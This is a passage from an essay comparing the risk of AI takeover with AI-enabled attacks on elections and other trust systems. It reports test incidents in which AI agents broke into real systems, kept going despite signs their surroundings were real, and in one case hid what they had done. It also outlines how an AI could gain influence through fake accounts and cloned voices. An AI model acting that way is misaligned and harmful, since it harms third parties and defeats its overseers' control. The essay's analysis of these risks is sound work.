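Attacks on trust systems may pose a smaller total risk than an AI takeover, even if they are more likely. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists several meanings of "risk", including the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. By this measure, a rare but enormous harm can be a greater risk than a common but smaller one.

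Suppose, for illustration, that automated attacks are certain to ruin 20 national elections by 2100. The table shows how bad an AI catastrophe would have to be, measured in ruined elections, for the two risks to be equal. The probabilities come from the surveys, and the last column assumes 100 national elections a year worldwide.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Equivalent number of ruined elections | Equivalent time with every national election ruined |
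|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 5,263 | 53 years |
| 3% | 667 | 7 years |
| 25% | 80 | 10 months |

Most people would probably consider human extinction worse than 53 years of ruined elections, which would make the AI catastrophe the greater risk even at the superforecasters' low estimate. At a probability of one in 15 million, the two risks would be equal only if the catastrophe were as bad as 300 million ruined elections. The result then depends almost entirely on how much weight a person gives to extinction.

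A government also needs to know how much good its spending would do. Suppose $100 million spent on election security would save two of the 20 elections, and extinction counts as 10,000 ruined elections. Spending the money on AI safety instead would do more good only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.02 percentage points. Nobody knows how to measure such a small change in the probability of an event that has never happened. Checking whether paper ballots and audits work is much easier, and that is a better reason to pay for them than the claim that takeover is implausible.

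People who prioritize the risk of takeover usually stress that it couldn't be undone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes their view that once somebody activates a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals, people can never regain control or change those goals, because the system would prevent it. People have more room to learn from failure when trust systems break down. For example, Romania repeated its election, and California improved its records after the Riverside case.

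This argument applies whether or not a takeover would kill everyone. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that about a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction. Together these figures imply roughly a 9% chance of extinction and a 26% chance of a takeover in which some people survive but lose the power to decide their own future.

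### How the comparison has changed in 2026

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely because it would depend on doubtful assumptions about intelligence and society, and because physical limits would constrain the system. It says that preventing suffering from current and near-future technology should come first.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that advances in AI methods, the development of useful products and their adoption happen at different speeds. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source.

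A reader can accept their essay and still be seriously concerned about fake accounts and cloned voices. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. Slow adoption offers less protection against criminals than against other dangers. A hospital may spend years testing an AI system before using it, while a fraudster can try a new tool the same day and lose little if it fails.

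*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that the essay doesn't account for how much superintelligence could change the world. The two sides disagree mainly about whether superintelligence will be built, and developments since 2024 have made that possibility harder to dismiss.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) recorded broad agreement that existing general-purpose systems posed no significant risk of loss of control, because their abilities were limited. Experts disagreed about later systems and had no agreed method for settling the question. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

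As of December 2026, the strongest general-purpose models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The limits of AI's abilities are therefore much less reassuring about the risk of a takeover than they were two years ago.

Several models have also entered real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to conceal what they did. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini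 hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) report similar incidents at other companies.

These incidents support some of the assumptions behind AI takeover scenarios. They show that AI agents can break into real systems and may keep going despite signs that they should stop. The agent in the British government test described earlier also tried to hide what it had done. But testers had given these agents hacking tasks, and there is no sign that any of them sought lasting power.

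According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed a call for slower AI progress that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei opposes a general pause but proposes letting governments block risky training and having companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

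Such calls are evidence that people with access to unreleased models take the danger seriously. They are weaker evidence of how large the danger is, because the companies might benefit from rules that burden their competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

AI takeover and attacks on trust systems need separate measures. Slower progress at the leading companies would give researchers more time to make general systems safe, but it would do little for trust systems, because criminals already use voice-cloning programs and anyone can download small language models. Similarly, a perfect defence against fake accounts wouldn't make a superintelligent system obey its owners.

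### Disaster without a takeover

The comparison so far has treated damage to trust systems as limited and takeover as permanent. Kasirzadeh questions this division by distinguishing two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. In a decisive catastrophe, a very powerful AI causes a sudden disaster. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and surveillance gradually weaken society until it collapses after an event it could once have survived.

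In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, a reply to *AI Survival Stories*, Vredenburgh uses this distinction to argue that the two-premise argument leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Humanity could fail to survive even if AI systems never become extremely powerful.

Bales breaks a similar idea into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will make each other much worse, and together they will be bad enough to cause a catastrophe. Bales assumes that no single group dominates the world, that people can still keep up with events, and that AI agents don't pursue unlimited goals. These assumptions exclude the best-known takeover stories. Bales aims to show that catastrophe is still plausible enough to study, but doesn't claim that it is the most likely outcome.

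Two harms to an election could reinforce each other and damage trust by more than the sum of their separate effects. In the earlier example of an attack on a voter register, 12,000 people had a problem at the polling station. If nothing else went wrong that day, officials could explain the fault and most people might believe them. But if realistic fake photos of ballot stuffing spread on the same day, the fault would make the photos more convincing, and the photos would make the fault look deliberate.

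But accumulation also depends on how quickly people repair the damage. Suppose an institution loses 5% of its public trust every year, then increases what remains by 4%. After 50 years it will have about 55% of its original trust. If it increases what remains by 5.3% instead, its trust won't decline. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small difference in the rate of repair can decide the outcome. Nobody has measured the real rates, and Kasirzadeh leaves open how to identify the point of collapse.

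Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe another slow route, which needs far more capable AI. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If AI does nearly all the work and the government relies on taxes from AI companies instead, it has much less reason to do so.

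Competition would drive this process, because a company that kept people in charge of its decisions might lose business to one that didn't. The winners could then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think this could permanently deprive people of influence even if no AI system tried to seize power and each one did what its designers intended. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

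Gradual disempowerment resembles the loss of an inefficiency-based defence on a much larger scale. In both cases, people relied on the need for human labour without realising how much it protected them. An attack with narrow automation makes the vote count wrong, whereas under gradual disempowerment officials could count every vote correctly while the winners had less and less reason to care what voters wanted. The theory requires AI that can replace people in almost every role, so it doesn't support the claim that narrow AI is enough.

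*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the more general point that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. If nobody trusts the register, the count or the courts that settle disputes, voters may be unable to choose a government that most people accept, even though no AI is in charge. So far, known attacks using narrow automation have caused nothing close to this.

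### How each danger could worsen the other

The two dangers are connected, although work on them may compete for money. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, argues that damage to public institutions would leave society less able to govern more advanced AI. Making individual models safe also depends on institutions that can decide what "safe" means and hold developers to it. The draft calls the two agendas "mutually dependent".

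Suppose a government asks for comments on a rule that would require outside tests before a company releases a powerful model. Opponents use AI to submit 100,000 objections, each worded differently. Reading them at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. The government could hire more staff or have AI summarise the comments, but it might also postpone the rule. A few months' delay could matter a great deal if several stronger models came out in the meantime.

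Checking identities would only partly help. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider a public consultation that keeps out nearly all fake commenters. If most real commenters let AI write for them, a well-argued letter loses its value as a signal, as cover letters have, and officials may misread public opinion even though nearly every comment comes from a real person.

A general AI system could also exploit the weaknesses that narrow tools exploit now. It could create fake accounts as easily as anyone else. It might not need to be extraordinarily persuasive if it could make an opinion look popular. It might not need to hack a bank if it could use a cloned voice to get an employee to send the money. Weak trust systems therefore lower the ability an AI would need to gain influence. Stronger ones would raise it, but they would do little to stop an AI that could take control by force.

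*What failure looks like*, an essay on how AI could lead to disaster, predicts that people will lose influence slowly at first and then perhaps very suddenly. It suggests that an unrecoverable catastrophe would be most likely when society was already vulnerable, for example during a war or after a serious cyberattack. A disputed election could make society similarly vulnerable if nobody had clear authority to respond.

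Some precautions, such as paper ballots and phone calls to confirm large payments, could hinder both an advanced AI agent acting for itself and a criminal with a simple tool.

Other precautions could make it easier for people to seize power. A single compulsory identity register, for example, could help an authoritarian government shut out its opponents. In the February 2026 survey, 43 of the 59 safety leaders wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for instance by creating a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by AI itself, mainly because of the answers of those who expected AGI later.
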